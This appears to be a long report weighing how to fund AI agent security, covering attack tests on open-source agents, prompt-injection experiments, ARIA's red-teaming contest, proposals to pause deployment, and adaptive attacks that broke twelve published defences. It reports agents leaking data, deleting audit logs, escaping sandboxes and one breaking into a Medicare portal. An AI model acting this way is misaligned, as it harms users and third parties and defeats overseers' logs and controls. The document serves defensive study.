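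These cases are a good argument for tools, though not as strong as hindsight makes them look. After almost any break-in, an investigator can name an inexpensive control that would have stopped it, but before the break-in the company had hundreds of controls to maintain and did not know which one the attackers would test. Binance lost the money even though it had followed standard practice in June by replacing the computer and resetting the credentials, and it said it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats during the year.

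### Known defences that agents lack

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that defences go unused. An operating system such as Windows or Linux has to run programs that may be malicious, for users who may make mistakes, without letting either damage the rest of the machine. Pirch and colleagues argue that an agent's scaffold has the same job. They compare the language model to an untrusted user, the scaffold to the kernel (the core of an operating system, which controls access to everything else), and the model's input to a computer's working memory.

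They examined four open-source agents that run on the user's own machine and gain new abilities from downloadable packages called skills. Each was the most popular of its type on the code-sharing site GitHub:

- OpenClaw, the original, which aims to do as much as possible.
- IronClaw, a rewrite that puts security first.
- Nanobot, a minimal version whose core loop has fewer than 6,000 lines of code.
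- NemoClaw, Nvidia's protective wrapper around OpenClaw.

OpenClaw accumulated more than 100 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities within about five months of its release. Pirch and colleagues looked for nine mechanisms that operating systems routinely use.

| Mechanism | What it would do for an agent | What the four agents have |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tool interface | Tools reach files and the network only through narrow, checked calls | NemoClaw does this to some extent |
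| Process isolation | Each tool call sees only the data it needs | None of them has it |
| Sandboxing | Tools run in a sealed-off environment | NemoClaw seals off the whole agent and IronClaw some tools; Nanobot and OpenClaw leave it off by default |
| Permissions | Each skill gets only the access it needs | IronClaw has four broad permissions; finer control is rare |
| Network filtering | The agent contacts only approved addresses | NemoClaw filters all traffic, IronClaw only that of its tools |
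| Safer programming languages | The language rules out common memory errors | IronClaw's core is in Rust, a language of this kind |
| Small trusted core | Engineers have less privileged code to check | Nanobot |
| Protected logs | Nobody can erase the record | Most keep plain files that a malicious skill can overwrite |
| Separation of data from commands | Outside text cannot act as an instruction | No reliable version exists |

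They then tried 16 attacks. Each agent ran in a virtual machine, mostly with its default settings, and the attacker could only send the agent messages or supply things it would use, such as a skill. A monitor in the virtual machine's operating system recorded whether the attack had worked, for example by changing a protected file. They tried each attack up to three times and counted it as successful if any try worked.

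All 16 attacks worked on OpenClaw, and 11 of the 16 worked on NemoClaw. Seven of the 15 that applied to Nanobot worked, as did 7 of 12 on IronClaw. Two attacks worked on every agent. One got the agent to reveal another user's data, and the other got it to message a stranger.

Pirch and colleagues conclude that combining the mechanisms these agents already have would improve security "without novel research". In their tests, 10 of the 16 attacks failed against at least one agent, so an agent with the best features of all four might resist those 10. That would be a large improvement on OpenClaw and a modest one on IronClaw. The estimate is rough, since an agent can resist an attack by luck or because it lacks some feature. Nanobot, for instance, resisted two of the attacks on process isolation even though it has no process isolation.

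The other six attacks worked on every agent they applied to. Besides the two already mentioned, the attackers ran a program the agent had just downloaded, let one skill read another's data, overwrote the agent's memory and deleted its audit log. Operating systems dealt with comparable problems long ago by giving each user and process a separate space, but somebody still has to adapt that solution to agents. Pirch and colleagues suggest running each skill with a fresh input that contains only what it needs, and labelling every piece of text with its origin. They leave this to future work. Separating data from commands inside the model is harder, and they don't expect models to become resistant to injection in the foreseeable future.

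They go too far in saying that the choice of language model makes a negligible difference to a substantial part of the attacks. Their main test used Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. When they switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, only 5 of the 16 attacks on OpenClaw worked. They had not adapted the attacks to the new model, and an attacker who did so would probably succeed more often. Still, a better model seems to have stopped many of the simple attacks.

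Goel (2026), who works at Microsoft, reaches a similar diagnosis in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* for agents that companies run in the cloud. Goel attributes many of the risks to tools with too much access and to ambient authority, meaning powers that an agent inherits from the environment it runs in. For example, a coding agent may run on a machine that stores the password to a customer database. Any command the agent runs can read that password, even though nobody decided to give it to the agent.

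Goel built a small agent on GPT-5.1 and ran it ten times in each of four situations without defences. In one situation, the agent used a powerful command tool in 40% of runs when simple file access would have been enough. In another, it followed instructions planted in a file in 90% of runs. It exposed secrets in every run of the other two. Goel then added a simple remedy to each situation, such as a list of permitted tools or an environment without passwords, and these substantially reduced the unsafe behaviour. The percentages are weak evidence about agents in general, because each case had only ten runs and the situations were built to show the problem, but they show how easily it appears when nobody has limited the agent's access.

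These results also pose a problem for the tools-first position. If defences exist but developers leave them switched off, inventing another tool may not help much. Nanobot's sandbox works only on Linux, so its developers disable it by default to keep the program the same on Windows and macOS. It would help to spend a few months making the sandbox work on all three systems and then turn it on by default. Although such work is rarely impressive in an annual report, funders who accept this argument should pay for maintenance, safe default settings and independent checks.

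The known defences also came from earlier research. Process isolation grew out of work on sharing early computers among many users, and the study by Pirch and colleagues received public research funding. Their results support using existing research before it goes to waste, which is compatible with doing more research.

### How defences in use raise research questions

An organisation that runs a defence every day learns which problems matter because users complain, attackers adapt and some parts turn out to be unworkable, while a researcher who works only in a laboratory has to guess. Supporters of building tools first argue that this experience is a better guide to research than a theorist's judgement.

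For example, in 2004 Microsoft added data execution prevention to Windows XP, which stops a computer from running code that an attacker has placed in memory meant for data. Attackers turned to an older technique, assembling their programs from fragments of legitimate code already in memory, which mattered much more once the easier attack had stopped working. In 2007 the computer scientist Hovav Shacham showed how general this technique was, and controlling the order in which a program runs its own code became a major research subject.

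Permission systems for agents are raising similar questions. Goel warns of approval fatigue, as do Pirch and colleagues, in which a user who sees too many requests stops reading them and approves everything. Researchers can observe how people handle their four-hundredth request on a busy day in a product with a million users, but this is hard to reproduce in a laboratory with paid volunteers. They can then study which few decisions a person should make and which ones software can make safely. For Binance, the theft raised the question of how to withdraw an attacker's authorisations within minutes without interrupting honest transfers. The company says it is now working on a security research fund.

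However, this argument relies on field experience, which covers only the agents that people already run. Companies rarely let their agents deal with other companies' agents, so their logs contain little about collusion or cascading failures in large networks. An agenda based only on field reports would neglect these problems until they had done damage, even though they are the problems for which the case for early research is strongest.

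The experience also has to reach researchers. OpenAI knew of the Medicare breach for about a month before it told the Australian government, and the correspondence became public because a senator asked for it. Companies have obvious reasons to withhold such evidence. Unless somebody funds shared incident reports or a regulator requires them, each company will learn only from its own accidents, and academics will still have to guess.

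### What an operational programme contains

Security teams often organise these defences around zero trust. Under this approach, described in NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), the organisation checks each request, including who is asking, from which device and for what, and then grants only the access needed, for a single session. Older office networks, by contrast, treated every machine inside the building as safe. Anthropic published guidance in 2026 on applying zero trust to agents. The approach suits agents because a hijacked agent still has a valid login, so checking its identity once proves very little about what it does later.

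For the email assistant that received the request for tax documents, a programme of this kind could contain the following:

- A separate identity. The assistant has its own account instead of borrowing the user's, so the logs show which of them did what.
- Narrow, short-lived permissions. It may read mail and draft replies, but sending is a separate permission, and its credentials expire within the hour.
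- Isolation. It runs in a sandbox that contains no passwords and can contact only approved addresses.
- Approval of risky actions. The user confirms any message that has an attachment or goes to a new recipient, and only those, so that the requests stay rare enough to read.
- Protected logs. The assistant can't alter the record of what it read and did, and a named person receives the alerts.
- Limits and an off switch. It can send perhaps 20 messages an hour, and the security team can revoke its access within minutes from any device.
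- An incident playbook. It says who investigates, whom they must tell and how quickly, and the team rehearses it twice a year.

None of this depends on the model recognising the attack. Even if the injected text fools the model completely, the assistant can't send the tax files to a stranger unless the user approves. Goel's guidelines cover most of the list and add that designers should assume from the start that some of what an agent reads is hostile.

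Goel points out that sandboxes block some legitimate work, that human approval is slow, and that detailed policies take effort to write and can contain errors. A small firm without a security team will not manage all seven items. It might start with narrow permissions and the off switch, which limit the damage from the widest range of failures.

Government guidance is moving in the same direction. In an article on prompt injection for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C advises designers to put safeguards outside the model, such as blocking an assistant's access to privileged tools while it handles email from outsiders. In August 2025 NIST proposed adapting its standard catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions for single agents and multi-agent systems. In February 2026 it launched an initiative on agent standards and proposed a project on how organisations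 should identify agents and authorise their actions.

Much of the American work was still preparatory in May 2026, when Mahmood was urging the government to publish clear guidance on deploying agents securely. Mahmood argued for rapid practical measures but also wanted public money for research into reliability, because developers have no technical method that guarantees an agent will behave.

### False confidence and faster deployment

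The main objection is that such tools may make things worse. A company that installs a monitor and a sandbox may believe its agents are safe, and then run more of them with access to more valuable things. Mahmood's article openly aims to speed up the use of agents in business, government and the armed forces by making them more secure.

A simple formula shows when this would cancel the benefit. Let N be the number of agents, p the number of serious incidents per agent each year, and d the average damage. Then

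yearly harm = N × p × d

Suppose 1,000 agents have 0.02 incidents each a year and an incident costs $50,000. The yearly harm is $1 million. A tool that halves the incident rate cuts this to $500,000, but if the tool also leads companies to run 3,000 agents, the harm rises to $1.5 million. In general, a tool that cuts the incident rate by a fraction c raises total harm if it multiplies the number of agents by more than 1/(1 − c), which is 2 for a tool that halves the rate and 10 for one that cuts it by 90%. The damage per incident may also grow if companies start trusting agents with payments as well as calendars. The formula leaves out the extra agents' benefits, which could easily outweigh the extra harm.

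A user who reads OpenClaw's documentation would think the agent much safer than it is. OpenClaw has a formal threat model and a component that audits code for dangerous commands, but Pirch and colleagues found that the component recognises one such command only if its brackets are on the same line. They also warn about their own recommendations, since an agent that resists all 16 attacks may still be insecure, and a new defence can open new routes for attackers. Researchers have used adaptive attacks to break many defences that looked good in earlier tests.

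Supporters reply that people are deploying agents without waiting for them to be secure. Private users installed OpenClaw in large numbers while it was highly vulnerable to attack, and large companies have been expanding their use of agents despite their worries. Growth in the use of agents counts against a tool only if the tool caused it. If the 3,000 agents in the example would have been deployed anyway, the tool would cut the harm from $3 million to $1.5 million. Withholding it would leave those users exposed and probably wouldn't slow adoption.

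This reply works well for private users and for companies already committed to using agents, but it is weaker for cautious institutions. Mahmood quotes NIST's centre for AI standards as saying that security concerns "hinder adoption today" in US government agencies. Better tools would cause some of the extra deployment there, and the systems at stake include military ones. The quality of the tools matters a great deal in such places, because they would have to replace some of the protection that caution now provides.

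The risk of false confidence also varies between tools. If an agent is permitted to spend $50 a day, an engineer can check that limit by trying to spend $51. When a filter labels incoming messages "safe", that claim is too broad for anyone to check completely, and it can encourage users to stop paying attention. Funders who worry about overconfidence can therefore favour tools that limit what an agent can do over tools that judge whether it is behaving well, and can require each project to publish the attacks its tool failed to stop.

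## Doing both at once, slowing deployment, or waiting for AI researchers

Some people reject the choice between putting research first and putting tools first. ARIA is paying for both at once, in the hope that each will correct the other. People who want to slow deployment think companies made the mistake earlier, by releasing agents that nobody knew how to secure. Others expect AI systems to soon do much of the theory faster than people can, so they see little point in paying people to do it now.

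### Theory, tools and a contest

ARIA's Scaling Trust programme has £49.8 million to spend over about three years. ARIA's *Scaling Trust Programme Thesis* (2026) divides a secure dealing between two agents into four jobs. In the case of the accountant's agent and the tax papers, they might look like this:

1. Gathering requirements. The user says something vague, such as "be careful with my tax papers", and the assistant turns it into an exact security policy.
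2. Negotiation. The assistant and the accountant's agent agree on terms that satisfy both sides, for example that the papers go only to the firm's own storage.
3. Security reasoning. The assistant turns those terms into a protocol, choosing the encryption and the proof that it will demand before it sends anything.
4. Reporting. The assistant gives the user a short account of what happened, in a form that somebody can check.

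ARIA expects to concentrate on negotiation and security reasoning. It divides the work into three tracks, which are fundamental research, tooling, and a public competition called the Arena. ARIA's first call for proposals in February 2026 and ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026), which sought a company to build the Arena, planned the money as follows:

| Part | Planned recipients | Size | Length |
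|---|---|---|---|
| Research centres | 3 | About £2–3 million each | 6–18 months |
| Smaller theory teams | 4–12 | About £100,000–300,000 each | 6–18 months |
| Tooling teams | 4–6 | £200,000–2 million each | 3–12 months |
| Building and running the Arena | 1 partner | About £10 million | Up to 3 years |
| Arena prizes | Winning contestants | £8 million at first | Paid quarterly |

On these figures, the first round of theory would cost between £6.4 million and £12.6 million, and the first round of tools between £0.8 million and £12 million. If the prizes come on top of the £10 million contract, ARIA plans to spend £18 million on the contest, more than a third of the budget. Spending that much on a contest is unusual, since researchers often test a defence themselves in the time left before publication.

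For example, suppose a theorist defines what it would mean for one agent's message to be unable to manipulate another agent, and proves that messages in a certain restricted format have this property. A tooling team builds the format into a free software component. Contestants add the component to their agents, which rival contestants then attack. If an attack succeeds because of a programming error, the tooling team fixes it. If the code does exactly what the theorist specified and the attack still succeeds, the definition was wrong, and the theorist has a new problem to work on.

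ARIA will measure tools by how much they improve agents' results in the Arena, what they cost to run, and how many outside organisations adopt them. It sets no common measures for theory, because it doesn't want to impose short-term targets on researchers, though it tracks whether they rule things out. Its staff talk to every team at least once a quarter. At regular "build weeks", theorists explain their work to the engineers, and the engineers help contestants use their tools. All the software must be open source.

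### How the Arena would score agents

In an Arena challenge, several agents each receive a task and a set of security policies, such as a list of facts they must not reveal. They interact, then report what they did. Each agent gets separate scores for usefulness and security. ARIA wants to plot both on the same graph because either is easy to maximise alone. An agent can avoid leaks by never communicating, but then it achieves nothing. Most agents today are useful but insecure. ARIA also plans to record what each agent costs to run and how well it does across different challenges.

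Some contestants enter as red teams, which have no task of their own and try only to make other agents break their policies. ARIA will enter its own attacker and its own ordinary agent so there is always a baseline. Attackers can read the source code of any tool ARIA has funded, which makes this a much harder test than a list of ready-made injections.

The tentative plan is to divide £250,000 among the challenges every quarter and to add a grand prize of £1 million each season. Seasons are quarterly in ARIA's roadmap, so £8 million would last a little over six. Winners have to publish their agents to collect the money, which lets everyone learn from their methods but may discourage companies whose agents are worth more than the prize. Each quarter, ARIA can retire challenges that have become too easy and add new ones.

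An attacker who finds a flaw worth more on the criminal market than the prize has a reason not to enter a contest like this. A small group of competing agents also can't show how millions would behave, which is the question behind the $10 million call of June 2026.

As of early December 2026, the Arena has not opened. In February ARIA expected it to be live by the fourth quarter of 2026, in March it planned to launch in October, and it now says early 2027. The plan has also grown, which may explain some of the delay. In March, ARIA was thinking of starting with a purely digital contest and adding robots and sensors later. It now describes a physical space in Britain where agents run small businesses that trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products. ARIA is building this with Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design, and has published a first specification for comment.

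### When theory arrives after the tools

The main objection to doing both at once is that basic research and tool development move at different speeds. If engineers finish their tools while theorists are still settling their definitions, companies may adopt designs that the theory later shows to be unsound.

ARIA's first grants partly support this objection. As of October 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* described seven tooling projects and two theory teams. One tooling team, at the University of Edinburgh, is building a component that reasons about security for agents. Another project, ProtoSage and ProtoBench, develops and tests agents' ability to take apart and verify cryptographic protocols. A Cambridge group embeds watermarks in the movements of robots. The theory work includes research on whether confidentiality can be built into AI itself and on "self-proving" models, which learn to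 give a checkable proof with each answer.

ARIA had planned four to six tooling teams and at least seven theory groups. It has more tooling teams than planned but fewer than a third of the theory groups. It was still looking for all three research centres through a rolling call, which it reviews in quarterly batches. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives 31 October 2026 as the cutoff for the latest batch.

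The dates add to the problem. ARIA wanted its first contracts signed by 12 June 2026, and a tooling project in that round lasts a year at most. If the Arena opens in February 2027, a team with a one-year project will have about four months left to learn from attacks on its tools, and a six-month project will already be over. A research centre that applied in October might start in early 2027 and finish its first grant in mid-2028. But in mid-2027, about a year before that grant ends, ARIA plans to choose which tools to push towards adoption.

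This is less damaging than it looks, because theorists publish some results before their grants end. An impossibility result could come in the fourth month, and ARIA encourages applicants to plan work that can succeed or fail quickly. ARIA also intends to run a second round of grants in 2027, so some tooling teams will still be working when the first theoretical results come out. Open-source code is fairly easy to revise as long as few people depend on it.

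ARIA compares the theory it wants to Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which gave engineers an exact definition of information. Shannon published it in 1948, when the telegraph was already about a century old, and it was still enormously valuable. This history supports funding theory and tools at once more than it supports putting theory first. But unlike noise on a telegraph line, attackers look for weaknesses, so agents that run for years on an unsound design could do a lot of harm before a comparable theory exists.

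ARIA may have received more good proposals for tools than for theory. It told applicants that AI research was already very empirical and that it didn't want to focus too much on immediate use, so the imbalance is probably not deliberate. But if it persists, Scaling Trust will mostly fund tools, with some theory. ARIA could guard against this by holding back part of the adoption money until the research centres are running.

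Other organisations are trying to connect research and practice for much less money. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of the most serious software vulnerabilities, announced an Agentic Research Council in June 2026. Poireault (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reports that the council will keep a public list of research topics, hold regular working groups and sponsor doctoral students. Its first topic is the security of multi-agent systems. John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads OWASP's work on agents, said that researchers and practitioners already inform each other, but only ad hoc. A list of topics costs almost nothing and could stop academics from working on problems that practitioners have already solved. But nobody has to work on the listed topics, and the council is too new to have results.

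The British government and the network company Cisco backed a programme for small companies in 2025. The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR, 2025) asked the firms to work on the directories agents use to find one another, the protection of company data that agents retrieve, and security tools for the platforms agents run on. Academics and officials helped the firms develop their ideas. The platform work did not cover the behaviour of the agents themselves, and the programme was much closer to product development than ARIA's theory track is.

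### Slowing or limiting deployment

If nobody knows how to secure AI agents, one option is to stop selling them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, argued for this in October 2026 after a news report about incidents with Anthropic's agents. *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (Marcus, 2026) compares such agents to a car with defective brakes. Marcus wants the US government to recall them temporarily, until companies can fix them, and considers the administration's request for more disclosure far too weak.

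*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face, makes a more limited proposal. It ranks systems by how much control people hand over, from those in which a model's output has no effect on what the program does next to those that write and run new code of their own. The paper argues that the risks to people grow with each level. It opposes building systems at the highest level but accepts agents that leave some control with a person.

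Some advice concerns particular uses. In December 2025 the research firm Gartner told companies to block AI browsers, in a note titled *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*. David C's article on prompt injection for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre gives the milder advice that a system may be a poor use for a language model if it can't tolerate the risk that remains after safeguards are added. This advice doesn't depend on any forecast about AI, and companies can follow it without waiting for a law.

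The heads of the AI companies entered the debate in September 2026. *AI industry leaders call for development to slow down* (Ruwitch and Martínez, 2026) reports that this followed a string of security incidents involving agents and a high-profile resignation. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Techdirt, 2026) counts three major cases in which agents got out of their sandboxes, and objects to the word "rogue" because it obscures the real issues. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked AI companies to slow their rollout of increasingly powerful tools, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). *Cyber attacks?* (EconoTimes, 2026) lists cyberattacks, bioterrorism and swarms of agents among the essay's concerns.

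Amodei's proposal would slow the rollout of new models but leave today's agents running with the permissions they already have. Underhill (2026), in *AI Slowdown Debate Leaves Security Teams With a Bigger Problem*, points out that security teams still have to protect the agents already running in their organisations. A month before the essay, Anthropic had made software the default approver of its coding agent's actions in most new sessions. So a company can support slower development while its existing agents act with less supervision.

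*Google DeepMind Admits Large-Scale AI Agent Deployment Is Unsafe Today* (Montti, June 2026) reports a Google DeepMind scientist's view that any system will naturally fail at scale. Banks and power grids also fail at scale, and people run them with backups and emergency procedures. The remark is a reason to prepare for failures, but it gives little support for recalling deployed agents.

### What a pause would cost

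Critics of a slowdown usually argue first that a company that withdraws its agents will lose customers to one that doesn't. Governments have the same worry about one another. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the American proposals a "Cold War tactic". A general slowdown therefore needs an agreement between countries that don't trust each other. This objection is much weaker against limits on particular uses. A hospital that keeps agents away from its prescribing system gives no advantage to a foreign rival, and it may gain patients' trust.

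A recall would also be hard to enforce. A government can order Anthropic or OpenAI to switch off a service, but OpenClaw runs on people's own computers and anybody can copy its code. A recall would mainly affect the companies that have security teams and are willing to obey. Governments are also slow. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. The products would probably have changed by the time a legislature had defined "open-ended agent".

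Slowing deployment would also mean losing the benefits of agents. ARIA imagines a small clinic and a research team whose agents set up a privacy-preserving exchange of health data in seconds, which today would require lawyers and cryptographers. It also expects agents to free people's time for things they care about more. But these benefits depend on secure agents, which mostly don't exist yet, so they are a better reason to fund security than to keep insecure agents on the market.

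Whether a pause is worthwhile depends heavily on what the agent can do. The agent in the earlier example has 0.02 serious incidents a year at $50,000 each, so its expected harm is $1,000 a year. If it saves its owner $2,000 a year, withdrawing it loses $1,000 a year on balance. If the same agent could make large payments and an incident cost $500,000, the expected harm would be $10,000 a year, five times what the agent saves. These numbers are invented, but they show why advising against particular uses is easier to defend than recalling every agent. They also leave out who suffers the harm. When OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal, the costs fell largely on the Australian government, which had never agreed to the experiment.

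Some safety researchers hold a related view, that AI should advise people and never act for them. ARIA responds that agents are coming anyway and need secure infrastructure, though it adds that the two views are not necessarily opposed. The first point is fair from a funder with £49.8 million, which can't stop anyone from deploying agents, but it is a poor answer from the companies that deploy them.

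A pause also achieves little unless somebody uses the time. If companies kept their agents away from other companies' agents until 2029, the projects in the June 2026 call could finish first. But researchers would lose much of the field experience that supporters of tools value, and would have to rely on testbeds and contests. A slowdown would mostly make slow research more useful, because the results would be more likely to be ready before the danger arises, but it wouldn't settle how to divide a security budget.

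### Leaving the theory to AI

The idea of leaving research to AI is older than today's agents. In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), OpenAI's Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu wrote that they did not need a solution that would work for every future system. They aimed to build an AI that could do better and faster research than humans on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. In 2023 OpenAI promised the team working on this a fifth of the computing power the company had secured, but it dissolved the team less than a year later. By the same reasoning, if AI will soon prove theorems cheaply, a funder of agent security could pay for tools now and theory later, at a much lower price.

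The abilities this plan needs have arrived faster than most people expected. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted it in November, although Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, wrote that the earlier human work it rests on had not received proper credit. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...*, describes another proof from that November, which settles how many arithmetic steps the Fourier transform needs in the standard model of such computations. People had studied the transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies, for decades. In the same month, mathematicians using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis.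 Theorems about agents' messages are therefore probably not too hard for such systems.

AI is also speeding up research inside the companies. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Google DeepMind's safety team tells applicants in its job advertisement *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that most people who choose not to use coding agents in the engineering interviews will probably fail.

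METR's figure measures how fast models improve, not how fast people learn to secure them. Companies have enormous budgets for improving models and can easily measure progress with tests that have right answers. Security research could speed up by more than a factor of two, or by much less. Faster progress also brings more capable agents sooner, so the problem will grow while a funder waits for AI researchers.

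A short calculation shows what waiting would save. Let D be the years a project would take at today's speed, w the years until good AI researchers arrive, and k how many times faster they work. For a project that would still be unfinished when they arrive,

finish if the funder waits = w + D/k

finish if people start now and hand over = w + (D − w)/k

Starting now therefore brings the result forward by w/k years. Suppose D is 4 and w is 1. If AI researchers are twice as fast as people, waiting gives a result after 3 years and starting now gives one after 2.5. If they are ten times as fast, waiting gives a result after 1.4 years and starting now gives one after 1.3, so paying theorists for a year brings the result forward by about five weeks.

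This is a strong argument against paying people for work that AI will soon do ten times faster, but it assumes that every stage speeds up equally. Suppose instead that one of the four years is spent watching agents trade in a real market, and that AI speeds up only the other three years of theory and code. A team that watches the market first and then hands the rest to AI finishes after 1.3 years. A team that waits a year before watching the market finishes after 2.3. In this case, starting early saves a full year, so it matters which stages will stay slow.

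### What AI may not speed up

The major proofs of 2026 answered questions that people had already stated exactly. Bernhard Riemann published his hypothesis in 1859, and the official description of the Yang–Mills problem dates from 2000. Agent security has few questions stated that exactly. ARIA says the field lacks basic definitions, even for robust communication, and that without them nobody can prove that a system is secure. For example, if two sellers' agents raise their prices on the same day without communicating, a theorist has to decide whether that counts as collusion before anyone can prove that a market prevents it. Courts have long argued over the same question about human sellers. An AI system can quickly propose many definitions, but people still have to choose one, partly because the choice depends on what kind of market they want.

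A proof also has to fit the real system. The result on the Fourier transform counts arithmetic steps, but a real computer also spends time moving data. In security, a poor fit can be dangerous. In 2005 researchers proved that the procedure a device uses to join a protected Wi-Fi network had certain security properties. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke the protection by making devices install the same encryption key twice. The proof was correct, but it didn't model how a device installs its key. The email assistant's rule about known contacts has a similar gap, as the case of the accountant's agent shows.

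AI will help with this step too. An automated attacker can try thousands of tricks on running software, much as OpenAI's did with the Atlas browser, and report where the software's behaviour differs from the mathematical description. AI will be less useful for systems that don't exist yet, such as large networks of agents from different companies.

Adoption may be the slowest part. Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, interviewed Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind in December 2025. In Wiblin's summary, Shah thinks getting safety work implemented inside a company with competing demands is a bigger challenge than working out what to do. Nanobot's unused sandbox is an example. Coding agents could make it easier to get the sandbox working on every operating system, but somebody still has to accept a slightly slower or less convenient product.

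The plan also relies on the AI agents it is supposed to secure. A laboratory that hands its security research to AI has to run many capable agents, with access to code and networks, before anyone has fully worked out how to control them. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was doing research at the time. This reliance hardly matters for theorems, because a small, trusted program can check a proof no matter who wrote it, and people only need to read the theorem's statement carefully. Experiments have no comparable check. If an agent reports that a new monitor caught 99% of attacks, somebody has to check how the agent chose the attacks and whether it ran them at all.

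ARIA is investing in both AI researchers and human experts. It describes four levels of AI skill in security, from an assistant that suggests options to a researcher that discovers new cryptographic building blocks by itself, and it wants to fund work on systems that design protocols and prove them secure. It is also trying to start research centres that would train and attract human experts. Doing both is sensible because ARIA will need people who can judge which correct theorems are useful if AI researchers arrive soon, and the centres will already be working on the theory if they arrive late.

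A funder who accepts most of the case for waiting would do best to spend now on things that take time to put in place: records of how agents behave in real use, testbeds, exact problem statements, and engineers inside companies who can get a finished defence deployed. A three-year grant to prove theorems by hand is much harder to justify than it was in 2024.

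## Do defences hold up without a theory behind them?

If engineers can secure agents by trial and error, funders have less reason to pay for theory first. How well trial and error has worked depends on the kind of defence. A model-level defence tries to keep the model from obeying injected text, either by training the model or by filtering what it reads and writes. A system-level defence limits what the model can do if it obeys anyway. Model-level defences have repeatedly failed against attackers who studied them, although the newest models resist much better. Some system-level defences come with a guarantee based on theory that is about fifty years old.

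### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published model-level defences. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but developers usually test such defences with a fixed list of known attacks, or with a general-purpose automated attack that uses little computing power. Nasr and colleagues, many of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, instead adapted their attacks to each defence and used plenty of computing power. They checked successful attacks by hand to make sure they had beaten the defence and not just exploited flaws in the scoring.

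| Approach | Defences | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the model's instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on examples of attacks | StruQ, MetaSecAlign, Circuit Breakers | 96% for MetaSecAlign, 100% for the other two |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% for PIGuard, above 90% for the other three |
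| A hidden test for signs of tampering | Data Sentinel, MELON | 95% for MELON, every case for Data Sentinel |

RPO and Circuit Breakers are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its rules. The other defences are mainly for prompt injection. On AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated tasks for agents, the benchmark's own fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate for attacks against it. A company choosing a defence by these figures would have had no warning that other attacks might succeed far more often.

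The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of cases, the best automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time. The participants had only limited information about the systems they were attacking.

Each defence faced its own tests, so the table can't show which one is best. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence could fail but did not measure how much effort it took. A criminal who copies an attack from the internet might well fail where they succeeded, so they still consider filters a useful part of a larger defence. But many of the successful attacks looked harmless, and a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate mail.

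People who want theory first can point out that testing alone can't show that a defence is secure, because a test that finds no successful attack may only mean that the testers missed one. Cryptographers avoid this problem by defining security against every possible attacker with a stated amount of computing power, including those who use attacks nobody has thought of yet. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) tries to bring this kind of definition to AI systems. According to the paper, model-level defences improve safety in general but can't serve as a universal solution.

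Image recognition offers some encouragement to the other side. For years, researchers broke one defence of image classifiers after another, often with variants of simple attacks. According to Nasr and colleagues, one kind of training did give meaningful protection, though only against the types of attack it included. Developers generated the strongest attacks they could during the training, instead of preparing a list beforehand. OpenAI's training of the Atlas agent follows a similar principle. So the failure of the 12 defences doesn't show that all training will fail.

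### How well the newest models resist

Anthropic's figures on prompt injection have improved quickly. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, describes the company's pre-release tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the main results. No attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios with a browser agent. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8. Five weeks after the Opus 5 card, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share one underlying model. Anthropic describes that model as its most robust so far on the external injection benchmark.

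The companies do not all test in the same way, so they are hard to compare. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2, an older model, covers robustness to known injection attacks. Most of the 12 defences also scored well on known attacks before anyone adapted an attack to them. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Some testing is now shared. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta worked with Gray Swan and the American and British governments' AI institutes on a large public competition (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

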